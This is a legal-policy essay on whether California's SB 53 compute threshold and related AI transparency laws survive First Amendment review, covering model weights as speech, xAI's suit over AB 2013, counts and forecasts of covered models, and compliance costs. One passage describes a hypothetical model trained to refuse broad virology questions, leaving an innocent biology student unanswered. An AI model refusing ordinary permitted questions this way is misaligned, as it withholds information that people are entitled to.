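The argument for protecting model weights usually starts with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused. The Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion for rehearing by a larger panel, but the department settled first. The opinion is not binding, but other courts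 have borrowed its reasoning.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people read too much into the case. He says a programmer can learn from a page of source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading model weights, which are billions of numbers that mainly instruct a machine. He borrows legal scholar Orin Kerr's analogy that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

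He allows some exceptions. If a developer released weights as a protest against AI regulation, *O'Brien*, the draft-card-burning case, would apply. A limit on weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's machine code. But most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) likewise expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights.

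Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the best case for the other side. He limits it to language models and treats their weights as data rather than instructions. The weights encode an enormous body of human writing, and people choose what it includes and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. *Moody* held that a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, and Paradis sees no reason to withdraw First Amendment protection when the compilation is a model.

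He also responds to the objection that nobody can read weights by comparing them to the marks on a compact disc, which are unreadable until a machine decodes them. He concedes that a model abstracts its sources far more than a disc does and generally doesn't convey discrete ideas, but he points out that the First Amendment also protects instrumental music, which has no literal meaning.

He applies this conclusion to laws that target a model's size, arguing that they are like laws regulating an image's resolution and should face strict scrutiny. His argument overlooks a step, because even if weights are speech, courts apply strict scrutiny only to laws that depend on content or have some comparable defect. Rock Against Racism's music was protected speech, yet the Supreme Court applied the intermediate test to the city's control of its volume. A compute threshold, which counts training operations,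 is more like a limit on volume than a restriction on the choice of songs.

If a court accepted Paradis's view of weights but applied *Ward*, it would have to treat each harmless model above the threshold as a protected work that the law burdens without any benefit. If eighteen of twenty covered models were harmless, the state's tailoring argument would look weak. But the burden on each would be slight under SB 53, because a developer may release any weights once it has published the required documents.

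### Outputs and the people who read them

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a chatbot's outputs generally express nobody's views, even though they look like speech because they consist of words. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of a corn pest that OpenAI's engineers have probably never thought about. It can also name a favorite Beatle whom neither the user nor anyone at the company would choose. Because developers build these systems to be able to say almost anything, the three lawyers regard them as tools for expression, which get some First Amendment protection but less than speech itself.

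Mark and Scher similarly argue that people who use a model to write something keep their own speech rights, but that the model has none. A federal judge in Florida was even more doubtful in a 2025 ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character.ai over a teenager's suicide. She let the suit go ahead and said the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech. The case later settled.

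Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that she should have started with the audience's rights. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court sided with readers and struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, even though the burden on them was small and the publisher was foreign. Barthold also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a Los Angeles bookseller faced punishment for stocking an obscene book he might not have read. The Court reasoned that booksellers who could be punished this way would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to choose from.

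He also argues that companies make editorial choices when they select training data, decide how a model should behave and set its guardrails. A newspaper editor likewise has a right to choose which articles to publish, even when other people wrote them.

The *Smith* argument is the more useful one against a frontier AI law. A developer might promise in its published framework that its model won't help anyone make a pathogen, and keep that promise by training the model to refuse a broad range of questions about viruses. A biology student with an innocent question would then get no answer. SB 53 would have helped produce that refusal without requiring it. In Barthold's view, a court should count such lost answers as part of the law's burden.

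Treating readers' access as the speech that matters would help a state defend its threshold. A model too weak to help with a pathogen gives its developer little reason to add refusals, so readers would lose answers mainly from the models the state is worried about. The burden on speech would therefore match the danger fairly well, even when many of the models above 10^26 operations are harmless. *Smith* also differs from SB 53 because the ordinance there punished the bookseller for what was in the book, while no California official penalizes a developer merely because its chatbot gave a particular answer.

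Barthold's argument is stronger against the laws he mostly criticizes, such as bans on companion chatbots for minors and on expert advice from AI. Unlike a compute threshold, those laws single out particular kinds of conversation, so he expects strict scrutiny to defeat most of them.

### The case for SB 1047

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that it would survive the *O'Brien* test. As Lawfare described the bill in mid-2024, it covered models trained with very large amounts of compute and models with equivalent capabilities. A developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain hazardous abilities, such as helping to create a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. If it couldn't, it had to take precautions against misuse, which would probably have ruled out releasing the weights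 openly.

They considered that "sufficiently tailored." It would not be if California rejected every certification without reading it, or deliberately set a safety standard that nobody could meet. But they thought the state could require experts to test whether they can get the model to design a new bioweapon, even if the developer had to shelve a model that failed the test. They compared this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

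Both of the failing examples remove the developer's option to certify that its model is harmless and avoid the precautions. The article's argument that SB 1047 was narrowly tailored depended on that option. The bill's clause on equivalent capabilities addressed underinclusiveness, since it could reach a rival whose efficient model used less compute. SB 53 has neither provision. A state therefore can't simply cite the article's conclusion to defend a bare threshold of 10^26 operations, although it can point out that SB 53 demands much less of a developer than SB 1047 did.

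Mark and Scher think courts would treat a law requiring official approval before release as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing scheme that can be constitutional if it has enough procedural safeguards. They think courts would be much less likely to uphold a law that classified AI research as secret, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If a court treated the disclosure-statement clauses in New York and Illinois as a license, it would look at how officials handle the filings as well as which companies must file.

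### AB 2013 in court

The only First Amendment ruling so far on a California AI transparency law concerns AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the training data for any generative AI system available to the public in California. According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, the law covers systems made available since January 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law exempts systems used solely for security, aircraft operation or national defense.

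SpaceXAI, then called xAI, challenged the California law on 29 December 2025 in the federal district court for central California. It claimed that the law would give away its trade secrets without compensation, was too vague, and forced it to speak. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) describes xAI's argument for strict scrutiny. According to the law's legislative history, disclosure would help identify and mitigate biases, and xAI took this as proof that California objected to certain viewpoints.

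Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal noted that the remark about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that no provision of the statute was meant to change what a model says. He concluded that the required training-data summaries were probably commercial speech, even though they don't propose a sale, because they help people compare products. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

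He then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. *Zauderer* lets a state require a factual, uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities, set a stricter test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. After *Fox*, the housewares case, "necessary" means roughly what it means under *Ward*.

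Judge Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries met *Zauderer*'s conditions, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. According to his opinion, xAI itself had proposed the more lenient *Zauderer* test, presumably as a fallback. xAI still lost under the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

xAI lost because the record contained too little evidence. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, though he added that a trial might show they were of limited use or that AB 2013 went further than consumers needed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which made it harder for xAI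 to claim that the law would do it special harm.

A developer that sought an early injunction against SB 53 would probably meet the same difficulty. Whether a threshold of 10^26 operations fits the danger is a factual question, and a judge who won't decide early in a case whether a dataset summary is useful is unlikely to decide that either. The advantage would shift to the developer at trial, because under *Fox* the government must prove the fit. By then California would need evidence about the models above and below its threshold.

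The company appealed, calling Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and almost 30 co-signatories filed a brief supporting the state. The group's lawyer, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer that he expected California to win but worried that repeated requests for injunctions could switch transparency laws off and on unpredictably.

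The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, nine days after it decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and raised their court's recent decisions on drug pricing and climate disclosures. Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result, and the climate decision partly supports each side. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and no ruling had been reported by 4 December.

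Which test the Ninth Circuit applies will matter more for SB 53 than whether xAI wins, because the fit of a threshold is likely to decide a case only under intermediate scrutiny. But the court could affirm on the ground that xAI hadn't shown enough to get an injunction, without deciding which test applies.

### A disclosure law without a threshold

AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold. A two-person company with a small image generator has to post a training-data summary just as OpenAI does, and no judge has had to decide whether California set a threshold at the right level.

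If AB 2013 survives, a state may argue that SB 53 must survive too, because a law that covers every developer burdens more speakers than one that covers a handful. The argument has some force under *Ward*, but SB 53's safety framework demands much more of each developer than AB 2013's dataset summary. A narrower law can also be more suspect than a broad one. The Supreme Court struck down Cincinnati's ban on 62 newsracks and a Minnesota tax that fell on 11 publishers.

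A defeat for AB 2013 would be just as hard to interpret. A judge might find that the summaries do too little for consumers, which would not show whether incident reports help prevent catastrophes. Or the judge might find that the law burdens small developers for no good reason. A size threshold would be the obvious way to fix that problem, so SB 53's thresholds would count in its favor.

The ruling is more informative about the method a court could use to review SB 53. Judge Bernal looked at the text of the statute rather than what its supporters hoped it would do, accepted that a disclosure can be commercial speech without advertising anything, and wanted evidence before deciding how well the law fit its purpose.

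### Reports as compelled speech

SB 53's publishing duties are the easiest part of the law to attack because they require a company to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains why court rulings on such duties have become less predictable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California had required of crisis pregnancy centers, and refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other topics are controversial too.

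The Ninth Circuit has accepted some First Amendment arguments against disclosure requirements. In 2019 it upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above recommended limits. Courts later rejected mandatory warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate may cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content, and to a law that required online services to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content.

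Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. SB 53's basic release report fits this advice well because its contents are as factual as those of an AB 2013 summary.

The safety framework is harder to classify. California chose its subject, as it did in the law on children's online safety, but the statute lets a developer decide how to assess the risk and conclude that its model poses none. In the 2024 social media case, the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already have. That could cover many frontier developers, but probably not the company with the mediocre chatbot. Compelled publication is the greatest burden for developers like this one, which have the least reason to be covered, because they may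 never have had a policy on pathogens and would have to write one.

How much the threshold's fit matters depends on which test the court applies. Under *Zauderer*, a poor fit would matter little, because the disclosure need only be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. The revenue threshold would even help the state, because it would make it harder for a developer to argue that the paperwork is unduly burdensome. Under strict scrutiny, California would probably lose if a developer proposed a less restrictive trigger.

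Whether the threshold would survive is hardest to predict under *Central Hudson*. A court would ask how many of the required frameworks and reports come from developers of harmless models, and whether those documents do any good.

The state would also have to describe its interest carefully. Bernal treated dataset summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose. If California defends SB 53's reports the same way, a developer can reply that customers of smaller models want the information just as much, so the 10^26 threshold makes no sense. If California says instead that the reports prevent mass deaths, the threshold makes more sense but the reports sound less commercial. A developer would try to make the state choose between these positions, although they are compatible, because speech can be commercial even when the state requires it for safety reasons, as with a warning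 label.

### Testing as conduct

SB 53 also requires a large developer to carry out the commitments in its framework, including any tests. Running a test is conduct, so *O'Brien* is the natural standard, and the question is how much speech the tests delay.

A testing requirement puts very little burden on speech when a model is harmless, because the model passes and goes on sale, perhaps a few weeks late. The tests may be expensive, but only the burden on speech counts under *O'Brien*. A model that fails must stay off the market until its developer fixes it, or carry restrictions, but that burden falls on a model that has shown some sign of danger. So even if 18 of 20 covered models turned out to be harmless, a developer would struggle to prove that most of the burden on speech served no purpose. The same figure could weaken the defense of a reporting requirement, because the developers of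 all 18 harmless models would have had to publish reports.

A developer's best reply is that the tests target speech rather than conduct. *O'Brien* applies only if the state's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and a test for biological risk examines the words a model produces. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court reviewed a ban on aiding foreign terrorist groups more strictly than *O'Brien* would require, because the challengers would have violated it by communicating advice, but the Court still upheld the ban. Salib and his coauthors would answer that a state regulates dangerous instructions because of what they enable people to do, and that courts have long allowed limits on speech that helps someone commit a crime. The objection is also weaker for a test of whether a model can break into a computer or escape its developer's control.

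The crudeness of a compute threshold helps in defending the law as content-neutral, because the threshold applies before anyone knows what a model will output. A trigger based on dangerous answers would sort models by their output and give a challenger more reason to call the law content-based.

### No reported suit against the threshold laws

xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act. In its complaint of 9 April 2026, described in Cahill's *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI claimed that the law's rules against algorithmic discrimination would force it to change Grok's training and outputs, compel it to publish statements about bias, and limit what users could read. The law covered "high-risk" systems used for decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Colorado has since replaced it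 with a narrower law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), so the case may never produce a ruling on these claims.

No suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had been reported in the news by 4 December 2026, though one may have been filed without coverage. The New York and Illinois acts haven't taken effect yet, but SB 53 has been in force all year. A developer below SB 53's revenue threshold faces no fine and has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. Developers above it may not object strongly to publishing what many of them publish anyway. National Law Review notes that even the Illinois bill, which requires audits, had some industry support.

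New York may be the first test of whether developers will keep holding off on lawsuits. Under state guidance, large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company that wants to challenge the disclosure-statement requirement as a license to speak must register or sue by the January deadline.

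## Counts of the models and companies above the line

A developer who argues that SB 53 burdens too much harmless speech needs to show how many models and companies the law covers, and how many of those models pose no real danger. In *Turner II* the Supreme Court had counts of cable channels, but nobody has figures that good for frontier models. Many developers keep their training compute private, and the release reports that SB 53 requires don't have to include it, so most public numbers are outside estimates.

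### Estimating training compute from outside

Many of these estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Where it can, Epoch calculates compute from a model's size and training data. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of those two numbers by six gives an estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the state threshold.

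If a developer hasn't disclosed those figures, Epoch can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the chips average 40 percent of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is about 3 × 10^26 operations. But if the run lasted 45 days at 20 percent of top speed, the total is about 8 × 10^25, and the model is below the threshold. Outsiders often have to guess both the length of the run and the chips' average speed. Some developers reveal only that training took "months," according to Epoch AI's *AI Models*.

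When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch's researchers estimate a model's compute from its test scores. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), they use models whose compute they know to fit a curve relating compute to score. They then find the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each benchmark and take the median. They tested this method by hiding the known compute of other models and trying to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For one DeepSeek model, the estimate was more than four times too high.

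An error of that size doesn't matter for a model at 10^24 operations, but near 10^26 it can change whether the law appears to apply. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, calls the estimate speculative, and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Anthropic knows the real number, so the uncertainty is a problem for courts and regulators, not the company.

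The benchmark method also assumes that models with higher scores used more compute, so a state can't use the method's estimates to prove that compute predicts ability.

### Covered models and companies so far

Epoch's table from mid-2025 lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, the European threshold. It also lists 22 models that Epoch's researchers believe are below that level, though they can't rule out that some reach it. Only Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

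Slightly later, Shen and Lim found in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds "currently capture only three models." These are presumably Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which appear in their chart based on Epoch's data. Epoch's mid-2025 table put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, so a revised estimate may have moved it across the threshold. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins also reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that only a few models exceeded 10^26, and they expected other major labs to reach that level soon.

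Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* instead claims that "no current foundation models meet this threshold" because the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. This is mistaken, since Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, was trained with more than four times the threshold. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, and Epoch counts this among its high-precision estimates. Even GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

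Brookings also estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That estimate is more believable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about models, because a company doesn't become a frontier developer until it at least begins training a model that will cross the threshold.

The best public figures for the end of 2025 are therefore three or four models and perhaps five to eight companies. There is no good count for 2026, because the year's leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, have no published compute estimates. A summary of findings that Epoch AI has updated since July 2026 still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Training runs have probably kept growing, since the same summary puts the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold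 a year, but developers have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers required for the simplest compute estimate.

A trial record could be much better than the public one, since each side can demand documents from the other. New York's registration requirement will also produce an official list of large frontier developers.

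The revenue threshold was a late addition to SB 53. In July 2025 the draft covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an amendment adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups." The enacted law set the threshold at $500 million.

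So far the revenue threshold seems to have exempted almost no one. All three models in Shen and Lim's count meet both thresholds, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run usually has large revenues or a parent company that does. That could change as computing gets cheaper and more companies with low revenue train models above 10^26 operations.

Besides release and incident reports, those companies would have some duties to protect whistleblowers, though lawyers disagree about which duties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists internal reporting channels as a duty of every frontier developer, whereas Singer and Phillips-Robins say only large frontier developers must provide anonymous channels.

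### Forecasts to 2028

A law that covers four models today may cover dozens in two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of covered models by projecting the world's supply of AI computing and dividing it among models of different sizes.

They assumed that total compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of one forecast (3.4) and the historical rate for training (6.3). In 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models, and in the two years after that, 30 percent. Historically, about 90 percent of training compute has gone to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about a tenth as much to models in the next tenfold range below that. They assumed this pattern would continue and ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the less certain inputs. The table gives their median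 forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in parentheses.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their model against the actual counts for 2020 through 2023, and every count fell within the 90 percent range. This is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 through 2023, which includes those years.

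The count of three models in late 2025 is at the bottom of the forecast range for that year. The true number was probably higher, because many models have no estimate, so the forecast has held up so far, though not especially well. Nobody outside the companies can check the 2026 forecast yet.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both forecasts rely on Epoch's database. Epoch's scenarios for 2027 also range widely, from about 10 models to about 80.

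A court may care more about the models' training compute in the 2028 forecast than about their number. The median forecast has 81 models above 10^26 operations, of which 27 are above 10^27 and about three are above 10^28. Roughly two-thirds of the covered models would therefore be between 10^26 and 10^27, while the largest would have used more than ten times as much compute as any model in that range. California justifies its threshold by pointing to danger at the frontier, and most of the covered models would be well behind it. However, the forecast totals are cumulative, so they include older models whose developers published their release reports years earlier.

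Neither forecast directly measures legal burdens. Both may overstate them by including Chinese models that may never be available in California. Epoch's counting method could also understate them, because it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model on the grounds that DeepSeek built the second from the first, whereas SB 53 can require a new report for each substantially modified version. Neither forecast counts companies, which matter more for the safety framework because a developer writes one framework for all its frontier models.

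### Adapting somebody else's model

SB 53 may be overinclusive when applied to a company that has never trained a large model. Many businesses download an open-weight model, one whose weights its developer has released, and fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own examples. SB 53 counts the original training too, so a fine-tuned version of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is also a frontier model, however little training the business did.

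Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, Airbnb would have to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes. It might not know that it qualified, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

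Airbnb would have a good defense, which Curl doesn't discuss, because a frontier developer must itself supply the computing power. The wording, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, is "has used, or intends to use." Suppose Airbnb fine-tuned a model with 400 billion parameters on a billion tokens of customer service chats. It would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or one forty-thousandth of the threshold, and Alibaba would have used the rest of the computing power that went into the model.

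The law measures a company's computing power against the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, so an official could try to add Alibaba's computing operations to Airbnb's. But this reading would deprive the words "has used, or intends to use" of most of their meaning, and courts generally prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. The state would also find it hard to defend, since it would extend the law to hotels, banks and retailers that have nothing to disclose about frontier research.

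Fine-tuning an open-weight model may not yet have put any company over the compute threshold. The largest open-weight model in Epoch's mid-2025 table was Llama 3.1, and fine-tuning it for customer service would leave total training compute far below 10^26 operations. Newer open models may be bigger.

Curl worries that excluding companies like Airbnb would also exclude companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. They could build on a very capable open-weight model and sell something close to the frontier without any duties under SB 53. He proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and exclude Airbnb. That would probably make the law both less overinclusive and less underinclusive, but officials would have to decide what "substantial" means, and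 a developer couldn't tell from its compute budget whether its business qualified.

He has the same concern about distilled models, but the gap is narrower than he suggests when one company makes both the large model and the small one. Training the large model makes the company a frontier developer, so it must report incidents involving the large model, but it can sell the small one without a release report.

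The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, though Curl assumes it can settle these questions by updating them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists none as filed. California has apparently issued no formal guidance on fine-tuning. Epoch reported, based on discussions about the AI Act, that European regulators seemed likely to leave out a fine-tuned model unless the changes significantly altered its risk.

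### Which covered models are harmless?

The developers' own findings do little to show that most covered models were harmless in 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it rated the model a medium risk for helping with chemical and biological weapons, below the level at which its policy would have barred release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. Neither company claimed that its model was dangerous, but a court could hardly find that paperwork requirements for either model were obviously pointless.

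Grok 4 is the closest real counterpart to the mediocre chatbot. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model at the time, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A challenger can use Grok 4 to show that developers get very different results from the same amount of compute. But a model about as good as GPT-5 is not mediocre, and nobody has publicly identified a clearly mediocre model that is covered.

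A covered model that passed its tests weakens the state's case relatively little, because the published results are still useful. Models that nobody ever had reason to think dangerous would weaken it more, and video generators are the most likely examples. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10^25 operations to train, but no published estimate puts a video model above 10^26. If a later version crossed 10^26, and a court found its output general enough to make it a foundation model, its developer would have to describe how it guards against pathogens and cyberattacks. An official could see from the product that it makes video clips and doesn't answer questions, so an exception for such models could work under *Ward*.

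The case for leaving out Airbnb's hypothetical assistant is weaker, even though its purpose is innocent. A model fine-tuned to discuss refunds may still retain the original model's information about viruses, and a persistent user might be able to extract it. The better argument for leaving Airbnb out is that Alibaba made the model.

The main threat to the state's case could come from the models forecast to cross 10^26 operations in 2027 and 2028, long after that much training compute has become ordinary. If free models can already do everything such a model can, the public will learn very little from a report on its catastrophic risks. A state that keeps its threshold at 10^26 will find it harder each year to argue that most of the burden serves its purpose.

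### What compliance costs

Even a few wasted reports could matter if each one were a heavy burden, so a court would also look at what the law requires of each company. California doesn't appear to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. Guides for corporate lawyers, such as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, list tasks rather than hours or dollars. The biggest task is the safety framework, which must cover ten categories. A company must review it every year and publish any major change within 30 days.

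Counting documents gives a rough idea of the burden on speech. A large developer that releases four frontier models in a year would publish one framework and four release reports, and send the state four confidential summaries of internal risks, for a total of nine documents plus any incident reports. If eight companies did this, the state would be requiring about 72 documents a year. A company that exceeded only the compute threshold and released one model would publish one short report.

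Much of this would exist anyway. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a developer can put the release report inside its system card, and Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for that reason. Under Kennedy's method in *Turner II*, the additional burden on OpenAI or Anthropic would mainly be the quarterly summaries and the legal duty to keep promises they had already made. A newcomer with no framework would bear nearly the whole burden.

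Compliance costs are small by industry standards. If compliance took ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. (Shen and Lim give $10 million for repeated violations, but the enacted law has no such penalty.) SB 53 imposes no waiting period, so the main delay is the time needed to finish the tests and write up the results.

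Requiring a developer to make statements is still compelled speech when the burden is low, but a low burden makes it harder for the developer to show that the law goes *substantially* too far. On the figures available for 2025, the law covers three or four models, none of them clearly harmless, so that argument would probably fail.

The burden could soon increase. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that Governor Newsom released on 18 November 2026. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. If the Legislature adopted these proposals and kept the threshold at 10^26, the developer of a harmless model could face outside testing from the start of training,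 in addition to having to publish a few documents. Much of that would regulate conduct, but a test that kept a harmless model off the market for months would also delay any speech a court thinks the model carries.

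## Studies of whether training compute predicts danger

A state that relies on *Williams-Yulee* needs a difference between covered and uncovered models that is connected to the harm. For a compute threshold, the difference must be that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are more dangerous than models trained with fewer. Counts of covered models don't show whether this is true. Most researchers who study compute have measured how well models predict text or answer exam questions, so a court would have to decide how much their results reveal about weapons and cyberattacks.

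### What scaling laws measure

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of data used to train it. Researchers train models of many sizes, record how well each one predicts text it hasn't seen, and fit a curve to the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard version:

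L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Training compute grows with both, so a developer that uses more operations, and divides them sensibly between model size and training data, gets a lower loss.

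A loss of 2.08 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.95, it is choosing among seven. This improvement is averaged over recipes, football reports, court opinions and everything else in the test text, so sentences about virology have almost no weight in it. The same improvement could come from better grammar in one model and from learning some biology in another.

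A scaling law can therefore show that more compute improves prediction among models built in the same way, but not at what point a model becomes able to help with a weapon. *Ward* concerns the fit between a law and the harm, and compute is at least two steps from harm, because it affects what a model can do, which in turn affects the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities a better proxy for risk than its training compute, and describes direct estimates of risk as still highly unreliable.

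Exam scores measure ability more directly than loss does. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, depended on their compute, release period and developer. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With release period and developer held constant, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

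### Hooker's critique and a later test

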